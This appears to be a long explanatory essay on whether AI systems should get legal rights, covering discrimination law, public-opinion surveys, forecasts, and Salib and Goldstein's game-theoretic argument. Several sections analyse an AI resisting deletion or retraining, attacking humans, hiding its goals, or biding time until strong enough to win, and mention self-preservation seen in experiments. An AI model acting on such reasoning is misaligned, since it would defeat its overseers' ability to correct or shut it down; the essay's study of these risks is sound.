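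The Equality Act similarly excludes political offices, such as ministerial posts, from its rules on appointments, but it does apply to political parties. A party that refused to select candidates because of their race could be breaking the law. If Parliament made being artificial a protected characteristic, parties might also have to consider AI members who wanted to stand for election.

Neither law binds voters, so someone who refuses to vote for a woman because she is a woman does nothing illegal. A secret ballot would make a ban almost impossible to enforce. Voters could likewise reject every AI candidate.

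### An employer that refuses AI applicants

Suppose an accounting firm in Ohio with 40 employees advertises for a bookkeeper. An AI agent with an excellent record applies, and the firm replies that it hires only humans.

Title VII covers the firm and the hiring decision, but the AI has no claim because it is not an individual and the firm rejected it for a reason the law does not list. If its developer was Chinese, the AI might argue that the firm discriminated based on national origin. The Supreme Court has described national origin as the country where a person was born or their ancestors came from, so the AI would first have to persuade a court that being built in a country counts as being born there. The firm could also reply that it rejects AI from every country.

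In WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026), Claggett said that House Bill 469 would prevent AI from being an employee. The bill as introduced would deny AI personhood and property, but it has no clause about ordinary employees. If a firm "hired" an AI, the wages would go to whoever was responsible for the AI.

In practice, the AI's owner would offer the firm a service contract instead of applying for a job. As a customer choosing a supplier, the firm could turn the owner down because it preferred human bookkeepers. If it turned the owner down for being Black, the owner's company might be able to sue under a federal law against racial discrimination in contracts, which would protect the company because of its owner's race.

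If Congress amended Title VII to protect AI, a firm that refused to hire an AI might argue that its clients prefer dealing with people, but courts have been reluctant to accept customers' preferences as an excuse. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that an airline could not refuse to hire male flight attendants because passengers preferred women. Congress would have to decide whether wanting a human bookkeeper, nanny or therapist is any different.

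Title VII also covers pay, so if the firm hired the AI, it might have to pay the AI as much as a human for the same work. This could remove the main reason for hiring the AI, unless Congress let employers pay it less. The AI would also need private-law rights to keep its wages or any compensation it won.

Copies would cause another problem. Title VII can apply to a policy that excludes one group much more often than another, even if the employer did not intend it. As a rule of thumb, American agencies have long treated a group's hiring rate as suspicious if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose 20 people and 980 copies of the AI apply for one vacancy, and the firm hires one of the people. The human hiring rate is 5%, so the rate for AI would have to be at least 4%, which would mean hiring about 39 copies. Counting all the copies as a single applicant would avoid this,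 but then the law would need a test for when two AI systems are the same.

To start a case, someone would also have to file a complaint with the EEOC under oath or affirmation. The EEOC could investigate, and the AI might then be able to sue. Congress could let the owner bring the claim, but the owner's interests could differ from the AI's. For example, the owner might accept a cash settlement when the AI wanted the job.

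Britain's Equality Act protects some philosophical beliefs, and a tribunal might decide that a sincere, serious belief in AI rights is one of them. A British firm might then break the law by rejecting a human for believing that AI deserves rights, even though it could reject an AI for being an AI.

### Substrate non-discrimination

The philosophers' case for protecting AI starts from moral status, which is how much a being's interests matter for its own sake. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a principle of substrate non-discrimination in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The substrate is what a mind runs on, such as brain cells or computer chips. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and conscious experience and differ only in substrate.

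Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the substrate a being is made of matters no more morally than skin colour, and they compare rejecting this principle to racism. A similar principle of theirs holds that it makes no moral difference whether a being was born or built. Neither principle implies that an existing AI has moral status, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not think the systems of their time had any.

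The principle is hard to apply because there is no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious. The Regulatory Review reports that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also reports that 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Ohio's bill would declare a future AI non-sentient even if it met the principle's conditions.

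Substrate might also determine whether consciousness is possible. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind on a computer does not create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. If he was right, an AI could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. No computer would then satisfy the principle, though it would remain true.

Another objection is that real AI systems differ from humans in much more than their substrate. Martin asks how a government should allocate votes to an AI's copies. If each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could win the election. A law that denied the copies separate votes because they multiply so easily could be fair even if substrate is morally irrelevant.

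Some philosophers and lawyers deny that individual abilities determine who deserves rights. Liebman mentions Richard Cupp, who bases legal personhood on a social contract among humans. On this view, a baby belongs to the human community even though it can't yet take on duties, while an equally capable animal does not. A critic could reply that companies are legal persons without belonging to any species, and that an AI might be better able than a baby to carry out legal duties.

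Moral status also does not settle which legal rights a being should have. A ten-year-old matters as much morally as an adult, but can't vote or take a bookkeeping job. Supporters of protecting AI from hiring discrimination would still have to show that preferring a human is unfair. That is harder to show for a therapist's job, where patients may want someone who has lived a human life, than for a bookkeeper's, where clients only see the accounts.

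## Who supports rights for AI, and whether granting them is safe

Few legislators would vote to give AI systems rights if the public strongly objected. State legislators have so far voted by large margins to deny AI personhood. The public is more divided, at least about an AI that has feelings.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has measured public opinion on AI rights since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect. Moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023.

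These percentages make support look stronger than it is. The institute counts people who only "somewhat agree" and leaves out those with no opinion. It also asks people to suppose that an AI is sentient. But in the next wave of the survey, a representative sample of 1,099 Americans in late 2024, only 17% thought sentient AI already existed, while 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

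If that belief were unrelated to support for rights, about 6% of people (0.38 × 0.17) would hold both views. The two are probably correlated, so the true figure is likely higher, but it cannot exceed 17%. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

Other surveys with different questions also found that only a minority supports rights. For *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults about nine groups, including sentient AI, animals, companies and people not yet born. About a third would give sentient AI legal personhood or the right to sue in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group. Liberals were more supportive than conservatives.

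Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) covers 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Of these, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, and another 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans'. 34% wanted no rights for any AI, however capable, and 20% were unsure. These users may be unusually sympathetic to AI, so the figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

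Support for AI rights could also weaken once people had to pay for them. Salib and Goldstein point out that people have often failed to grant rights that are expensive for them. Many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and consumers will pay little to prevent it. An AI's right not to be deleted or overworked would similarly make its services more expensive.

### How belief in conscious AI could create support

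Support for AI rights could grow quickly if more people came to believe that the chatbots they use are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned of this in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He sees no evidence that today's AI is conscious, but he worries about "seemingly conscious AI", which would talk fluently, remember its user, show a consistent personality and claim to have experiences. He thought developers could build it within two or three years by combining existing methods.

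Suleyman fears that people will believe the illusion that AI is conscious so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to stop encouraging this belief and to design products that remind users they are using AI. His employer, Microsoft, also has a commercial interest in opposing AI rights, because a company that sells AI would lose control over its products if they gained rights.

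Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT for a study published in 2024, and 67% saw at least some possibility that it was conscious. This is consistent with the 17% in the AIMS survey, because people can think an AI might be conscious without believing that it is. People who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to think it might be conscious. Using it may encourage that view, or people who see a mind in a chatbot may enjoy talking to it more.

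A few people have begun to campaign for AI rights. In August 2025 the Guardian described the United Foundation of AI Rights, a fringe group that Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, started with a chatbot called Maya. Samadi said that three people and seven AIs led it. Larger organisations are paying for research. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026), the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy invited proposals on possible AI sentience, including work on legal frameworks. Such funding does not commit researchers to supporting AI rights, but it may help settle whether AI deserves them.

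No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argues for its own rights. The closest evidence comes from older studies, such as a German experiment published in 2018 in which Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked volunteers to switch off a small robot. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying it was scared, and 13 of those 43 left it on. This shows that a plea can stop some people from switching off a robot in the moment, but the experiment did not test whether it would lead them to support legal rights for robots.

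In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people about 11 possible rights for AI and robots. Participants opposed most of them but favoured protection from cruelty. They became more positive after reading human-written text about the law, which either explained that other non-humans, such as companies, already have rights or corrected common myths.

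An AI that argued for its own rights could describe its supposed fears in the first person, which no human advocate could do. But listeners would know that it stood to gain, and might discount what it said. To test which effect is stronger, researchers could have the same model argue for itself to one group and make the same case for other AI systems to another, with a third group as a control.

The choice of participants would matter too. Many persuasion experiments recruit through Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues also gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users, who showed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample. The Prolific users were more liberal, and 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. But measured differences like these explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers could not reliably correct for it.

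### Why humans and AI might attack each other

Salib and Goldstein support rights for AI as a way to make a misaligned AI less dangerous. Their case does not depend on whether an AI is conscious or whether people feel sorry for it. It concerns an AI that can plan and has some chance of escaping human control, but would risk serious losses in a fight.

The company that owns such an AI wants all of the AI's work to serve the company's goals. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap is worth much more to the company, so it will want to delete or retrain the first AI. The law allows this, and the authorities would help the company if the AI resisted. An AI that can plan would foresee this and have a reason to disable the people who could stop it.

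Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. An "attack" by humans means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
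| AI leaves humans alone | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. So attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

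The threat of punishment doesn't help, because the AI already expects deletion and has nothing more to lose.

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the argument depends on their order. If a surprise attack were so destructive that the attacker got only 2,500, each side's best response to being left alone would be to leave the other alone, and peace could last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

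They also treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. In reality, a company that shuts down its AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore attack when humanity as a whole would prefer to wait.

### Why a right not to be deleted may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to forbid companies from deleting an AI without good reason. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans would then exploit the AI as far as the law allowed, leaving it with 1,500 and themselves with 3,500. The AI would obey because it could expect only 1,000 from a fight.

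That peace is fragile. Suppose an attack on an opponent that doesn't fight back yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The right must leave the AI with more than 1,000, or the AI will rebel. It must also leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will have no reason to exploit the AI. Together they need more than 4,000, but only 3,999 is available.

The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Humans give something up whenever they treat the AI better, so they would always be tempted to take the right back. They would be more tempted if they expected the AI to become stronger, since they would do better to fight it while it was weak.

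### How trade changes the incentives

Salib and Goldstein propose private-law rights instead because trade can benefit both sides. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing power, which it needs for almost any goal. At present nobody has to pay an AI, and its owner could take any payment it received.

Without a contract, each side is tempted to cheat. If both keep their word, each gains 3, but if one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If the AI can sue, a court will make the cheat pay, which cuts the cheat's gain to 2, less than the 3 from keeping the bargain.

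The AI would need two other rights to make contracts useful. It would need the right to own property, or anyone could take its earnings. It would also need the right to sue people who damaged or destroyed it, or a customer could threaten it instead of paying.

A contract in which humans and AI only promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Small trades avoid this problem. They also make peace more valuable, because an attack ends all future trade. If each trade is worth 3, then 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than the most an attacker could get.

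| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI trades | 0; 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trading is now each side's best option if it expects the other to trade, but attacking is still its best option if it expects an attack. Peace therefore depends on each side trusting the other to trade. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help build that trust too, by showing the AI that humans intend to cooperate.

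The model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Even if neither side is impatient, a 0.1% chance of the relationship ending after each trade would make attacking more profitable. If each trade were worth 300 instead of 3, peace would remain more profitable at any risk below 6%.

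The attacker's total also stays at 5,000 no matter how many trades came before the attack. In reality, years of trade would leave more to seize and might give the AI the means to seize it. The AI's best plan could be to trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But those groups had similar abilities and could not multiply at will, so the findings are weak evidence about trade with AI.

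### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something an AI wants, and an AI might become better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

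An AI might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. This works if the AI is short of chips, since people do not need advanced AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for something they also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then want to take the energy and let people starve.

Even without trade, the destruction a war would cause might deter both sides from fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and humans and the AI each had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more. But if the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. A peaceful deal would still be possible, though it might leave humans with very little.

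### What Salib and Goldstein say about other rights

Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AI should have political rights, because these could help or harm safety. If politics is mostly a contest over government spending, giving AI the vote would take money from humans, who would be tempted to reverse the decision. But an AI without a vote might fear that a future government would tax away everything it owned, though governments rarely do this to foreign companies because it would destroy trade that benefits the governments themselves.

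They do expect that some human rights would be dangerous if AI had them. A right to improve itself could let an AI quickly become too powerful to need people. A right to privacy would let it develop new abilities in secret and make it harder for humans to judge its strength. A right to reproduce could let it create an enormous number of allies.

### Barnett's broader case

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, suggests eventually giving AI agents many of the rights of adult humans, including the right to own themselves. He accepts that some controls on AI are wise and that nobody should grant every right an AI asks for.

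Barnett's main argument is that an AI has a reason to hide its real goals if it expects its owners to retrain it when they discover them. If it could pursue those goals lawfully, it could negotiate openly. He uses the familiar example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human, it would risk imprisonment or deactivation by stealing, so it would do better to earn money and buy paperclips.

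He also thinks people would lose little under the policy if AI turned out to share human goals, since such an AI could give its earnings to the people it wanted to help. But an AI loyal to one executive could give him everything it earned, and earning the money lawfully would not make the AI any safer.

A commenter on the essay compared Barnett's argument to giving burglars money so they don't have to pick locks. Whatever the law forbids, some AI will gain by doing it. The paperclip maker could make more paperclips if it owned property, and perhaps more still if it also secretly released a disease that killed people in its way. If releasing the disease would double its wealth but carried a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything, it would still end up with 1.2 times its original wealth on average (0.6 × 2).

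Barnett replied that people want different things too, and mostly cooperate because their institutions reward it. He thinks good laws would give most AIs, whatever their goals, no reason to harm humans. The commenter doubted that AI would behave like people, who have a strong desire to fit in and rarely consider elaborate crimes. Negotiating with an AI could also turn into extortion. If people paid it not to release a disease, it could demand more the next day.

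Property would give an AI something to lose, which makes fines and confiscation possible. These penalties help against crimes that courts can detect, but they do little when an AI expects to escape detection or when the harm is too great for any fine to make up for.

### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on modern AI, told the Guardian in December 2025 that giving AI rights would be a "huge mistake". He said that leading models had already shown signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that rights would eventually prevent people from shutting them down. He compared granting AI rights to giving citizenship to aliens who turned out to be hostile. Much like Suleyman, he also worried that people would make bad decisions because they feel that chatbots are conscious.

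Salib and Goldstein want AI to be able to sue people who destroy it, so Bengio's objection applies to their proposal too, although private-law rights need not include a right to continue existing. A law could permit emergency shutdowns and settle compensation afterward. That might reassure humans, but the money would be of little use to an AI if nobody switched it back on.

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, replied in the Guardian that people could not live safely with digital minds if the relationship was based on control and coercion. Anthis opposed both giving rights to every AI and denying them to all. Salib and Goldstein add that if an AI tried and failed to overthrow humanity, people would probably unite against it whatever its legal status.

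Much of this disagreement is about whether people can still control the AI. Granting rights to an AI that people can control would weaken a safeguard that works. Once people can't control it, the legal power to shut it down is less useful, and giving it a reason to cooperate becomes more attractive. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would do little to reduce the danger from an AI that people can reliably control, and nothing to restrain one that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. They think rights matter for the systems in between.

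People may not know when an AI enters that middle range, so Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. They argue that granting them early would add little danger, because people could still control a weak AI. The argument is less convincing if the AI's successors inherit the rights, or if the AI becomes stronger while it has them. By then many people might depend on trading with it and oppose taking its rights away.

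Rights could also help an AI gain power lawfully. Besides buying political influence, it could buy weapons, or computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would increase the danger if they turned an AI that had to bargain with people into one that did not. They suggest attaching duties to the rights:

- An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight.
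- It could not invest in weapons or political influence.
- It would have to record what it used its computing power for and cooperate with monitoring.

Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Governments could also prepare defences, such as a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people, and the defence would not have to work every time to make an attack too risky for the AI.

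These duties depend on governments continuing to enforce them. A persuasive AI could argue for repealing them, or help candidates who promised to do so. A ban on political spending would not prevent this if the AI was free to talk to voters, because that requires so little spending.

### If every copy had a vote

AI could gain political power much faster if it could vote. The science fiction writer Eric James Stone gives an extreme example in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*. He imagines that American law treats AIs as natural-born citizens and that courts strike down limits on their reproduction. A 17-year-old AI that wants to be president makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, the original is 35, old enough to be president, and the copies are old enough to vote, so the AI wins even if every human votes against it.

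The copies would differ somewhat after 18 years of separate experience, and some might prefer another candidate. Stone also points out that rival AIs could copy themselves to vote against the first AI. Humans would be an irrelevant minority in either case.

An AI would need far fewer copies to decide a close election. In 2024, Kamala Harris would have become president with about 230,000 more votes, divided in the right way among Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the copies in Stone's example. The copies would need to live in the right states, but it isn't clear what living in a state would mean for software.

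Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine the broader problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Software can reproduce as fast as hardware becomes available, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If the number of AIs doubled every week, a single AI would become more than 250 million in 28 weeks.

Beyond elections, Shulman and Bostrom worry that if each digital mind matters morally, a vast number of them could have a stronger combined claim to resources and influence than all of humanity. They think ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but naively respecting them could be disastrous for humans. They recommend changing moral norms and institutions, and planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create.

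Several rules could keep copies from taking over elections, but each has a weakness.

| Rule | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot vote | Copies add no votes | An AI that matters as much as a person would have no say |
| AI has no right to copy itself | Limits the number of AI voters | Someone could make copies secretly or abroad |
| All copies of an AI share one vote | Extra copies add nothing | Officials need a test for when a copy has become a different individual |
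| Each copy waits 18 years to vote | Gives humans time to respond | A patient AI still wins |
| AI voters elect a fixed share of seats | Humans keep their majority | Whoever makes the most copies controls the AI seats |

Salib and Goldstein support the second rule, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer need to trade with people. A shared vote would be harder to run. A company could make thousands of slightly different versions of a model and claim each was an individual. If officials counted them as one, they might deny a vote to an AI that had developed views of its own.

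A human candidate with enough money could also order copies of an AI that had learned to support him. The copies would have the legal right to vote, but he would in practice control their votes. Laws against buying votes might not apply, since he would be creating voters without paying them. To prevent this, election officials would have to check how each AI voter came to hold its opinions, which no democracy does for human voters.

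## Estimates of when it might happen

Published forecasts cover most steps of the argument, but their definitions of success differ widely. One betting market put the chance of an AI winning office at 28%, but its definition includes the election of a person who promises to obey an AI. Another put the chance at 4% under a stricter definition, in which American law must recognise the AI itself.

Most of the figures come from two websites. On Manifold, people bet play money called mana, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. On Metaculus, people enter a probability or a date without staking anything, and the site later scores their accuracy.

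### Persuasion

The best-known prediction is about which ability AI will gain first, and it gives no date. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. The post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, doesn't define either ability.

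Without a definition, people disagreed about whether it had already happened. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) quotes two opposite reactions from the following week. Aiden Buzzetti, head of the conservative group the Bull Moose Project, said there was "nothing to it right now". Phil Siegel, founder of a centre that studies disaster preparedness, thought some AI had already reached that point.

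By May 2026, AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a new persuader drawn at random from any group like those they tested, such as laypeople or debaters, would have a less than 0.1% chance of doing better than AI. The first half of Altman's prediction came true within about two and a half years if "superhuman" means more persuasive than skilled people in text, but it has not come true if the word means able to get almost anyone to do almost anything.

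The second half of Altman's claim is harder to judge because "well before" describes a gap between two events, and only the first has happened. Nobody has shown that an AI surpasses people at intellectual work in general. If that doesn't happen until 2040, Altman will clearly have been right, but if it happens next year, the gap will have been fairly short.

Altman has since moved his emphasis away from deliberate persuasion. According to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. That concern is closer to the experiment in which GPT-4o shifted people's views on feminism without being told to take a side.

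A forecast with a precise test can fail in a different way, when the measurements it depends on stop. In February 2025, ten people on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2025) gave a 41% chance that OpenAI would report a model rated High or above for persuasion, before safeguards, by the end of the year. OpenAI dropped its specific persuasion evaluations that year. Without those evaluations, OpenAI was unlikely to report a High rating, so the lack of one would be weak evidence of how persuasive its models had become.

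### Deciding an election

In 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari thought it quite likely that AIs would play a bigger role than humans in the 2028 US presidential election, according to the entry *Yuval Noah Harari* on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks predictions about AI.

Whether he is right depends on what "role" means. AI could easily write more of the campaign's words than people do, since one program can send millions of messages. It would be much harder for AI to change more votes than the candidates, the economy and party loyalty do, and nobody could easily prove that it had.

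### Winning office

Three Manifold markets ask about AI in office:

| | Elected official by 2040 | High US office before 2040 | US president by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% (April 2025) | 4% (July 2025) | 8% (March 2026) |
| Number of traders | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Where | Any UN member state | United States | United States |
| Which office | Any that takes at least 10,000 votes to win | President, vice president, Congress or Supreme Court | President |
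| Does appointment count? | No | Yes | No |
| Does a human stand-in count? | Yes | No | No |

Manifold's market *Will any AI or algorithm be elected as a state official* allows a person to legally hold the seat, as long as the campaign presents the AI as the real candidate and gives the impression that it will make the decisions. Nobody has to check whether it does, and its code may change during the term. Victor Miller's campaign for VIC would have qualified if he had won with enough votes. The market's creator wanted to measure how far people trust AI over humans, so the rules require only a promise to voters.

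The Manifold market *Will an AI hold a high national office in the United States* counts only an AI that makes its own decisions, not a person who relies on AI. US law must also recognise the AI as eligible and let it use the powers of the office, so the forecast is as much about legal change as about voters.

Geography and the level of office widen the gap further. The 28% market covers more than 190 countries and includes regional and city elections, and as one commenter pointed out, it only has to happen once. The 4% market covers 546 positions in one country, though it also allows appointment. This matters because under the age rules, a system built after 2014 would be too young to enter Congress before 2040, even if a court treated its creation as a birth. The Constitution sets no age or citizenship requirement for Supreme Court justices, so without an amendment the court would be the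 most open route. A president would still have to nominate an AI, and the Senate would have to confirm it.

The threshold of 10,000 votes is low for a national election but high for many local ones. The creator chose it because a candidate in Brazil can sometimes become a city councillor with 45 votes, which a large family could supply. In VIC's race in Cheyenne, even the winner received fewer than 10,000 votes.

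No AI candidate has yet come halfway to 10,000 votes, so the 28% forecast looks high. There has been about one such campaign a year since 2018. At that rate, there would be about 14 more by 2040, and each would need a 2.3% chance of winning to give a 28% chance of at least one win. With 100 campaigns, each would need only a 0.3% chance. The forecast is most plausible if AI candidates become much more common, or if someone already famous offers to stand in for one.

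Manifold's *Will AI become president by 2060* requires an AI to win the election, meet every constitutional requirement and take office by 20 January 2060. The last inauguration before that deadline is in January 2057. Presidents must be at least 35, so the AI would have to date from January 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The chance should be close to zero without a constitutional amendment or a very unusual way of counting an AI's age.

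Metaculus forecasters seem far more sceptical. In October 2025, their median answer to *When will the United States have an AI president?* (2023) was later than 2299, the last year on the scale. But the 27 forecasters gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2203. If that chance were spread evenly over the years, about 5 percentage points would fall before 2060, not far from Manifold's 8%. They may well have thought later years more likely, in which case the chance by 2060 would be lower.

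In 2023, *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* called the age of non-human elected officials "far off". That judgement is reasonable, but it is a weak forecast because it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

A lesser step, a U.S. law written entirely by AI, might come sooner. The Metaculus question *Will any 100% AI-generated legislation be passed in the U.S. before 2040?* stood at 26% with 32 forecasters. Porto Alegre, Brazil, had already passed a law written by ChatGPT in 2023. If "100%" rules out even small human edits, a U.S. law written almost entirely by AI would not count.

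### How much the prices are worth

Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, and that it outperformed the other prediction markets in the 2022 US midterms. That record is good, but it comes from questions that have already closed, and few of those can have been about events decades away. An average error of 4 points is also as large as the estimate for high US office.

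These prices are based on very little play money. Traders in the market on high US office had exchanged 271 mana in total, about a quarter of what Manifold gives one new user. One person with a strong opinion could have moved the price a lot.

Prices for unlikely outcomes also tend to stay too high in markets with distant deadlines. Someone certain that no AI will hold high US office could pay 0.96 mana for a bet that returns 1 mana in 2040, but a gain of about 4% over more than 14 years gives them little reason to bet. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which compiled median forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus in June 2026, warns readers not to treat specific months or years as definitive.

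### Gaining rights

Very few forecasts about AI rights have been checkable so far, and one of those was far off. In March 2022, before the Sentience Institute released its 2021 survey results, 30 people predicted the share of Americans who would support legal rights for sentient AI. The median in Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022) was 15%, but the survey found 37%. The forecasters were only estimating what people already thought, rather than predicting the future. One miss doesn't show that forecasters always underestimate sympathy for AI, but it is a reason to treat their figures as rough.

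The next table shows Manifold's prices from May 2026. They were listed beside a separate market about American courts, *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person*, which stood at 27%.

| What would have to happen | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A country's government legally recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights | Before 2029 | 35% |
| A country grants an AI legal personhood | End of 2030 | 22% |
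| AI gets legal rights or protection from abuse somewhere in the US | Before 2035 | 36% |
| US federal law recognises property rights for AI | Before 2040 | 38% |
| A country grants legal rights to any new non-human entity, such as AI, robots or aliens | End of 2040 | 54% |
| Some AIs get legal protection from cruelty in the US | Before 2050 | 73% |

The top two rows are hard to reconcile because recognition as a person has a higher chance than legal personhood, even though it has less time to happen. The wording differs slightly, and a government might call an AI a "person" in some limited sense without giving it full legal personhood. But under the orthodox theory, anything with a legal right is already a legal person, so the two events would be almost the same.

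The forecasts of property rights conflict more clearly. Manifold's *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* requires federal law to give AIs at least two of three powers: to own assets, keep accounts and make transactions. These rights must be comparable to those of a company or trust. Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* accepts any property right, however restricted, under state or federal law, and allows ten more years. Almost anything that satisfied the first market would satisfy the second, so the second should have the higher probability. But it stood at 30% in September 2025, with 25 traders, and the first stood at 38% in December, with five traders, so at least one of the prices must be wrong.

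Neither market covers companies that an AI controls, and the broader one expressly excludes them. Shawn Bayern's method of putting an AI in charge of an LLC would therefore not count, however much property the company owned.

Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold also differ for another question, *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse*, which covers anywhere in the US before 2035. On Metaculus, 213 forecasters put the chance at 22% in December 2024, and the figure was 15% by November 2025. Manifold's market with the same wording was at 36% six months later. The Metaculus figure draws on many more people, and it fell during a year in which AI improved quickly and more state legislatures considered bills against AI personhood.

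Protection from cruelty has the highest chance in the table. Manifold's *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty* would count a law in a single state, and lawmakers could pass one without letting an AI own anything, just as they protect dogs without letting them own property. None of these questions is about when AI will gain protection from discrimination. A useful forecast of that would have to exclude bans on discrimination by AI and specify whether a city ordinance counts, which settings the law must cover, and whether someone can enforce it on the AI's behalf.

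### What experts on digital minds expect

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and considered only those that could benefit or suffer roughly as much as a typical human. The median estimates of the chance that such a mind would exist were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

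The experts then assumed that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040 and predicted public opinion ten years later. The median expert thought that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds existed, 50% would want them to have basic protection from harm, and 30% would want them to have civil rights such as owning themselves. Only one expert in ten expected a majority to support civil rights for them.

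These figures are shares of the public, not the probability that a law will pass. If 30% of citizens supported civil rights for AI, a legislature might be very unlikely to grant them, or it might grant them because the supporters cared much more than the opponents. The figures also apply only if a digital mind exists by 2040, which the experts thought less likely than not.

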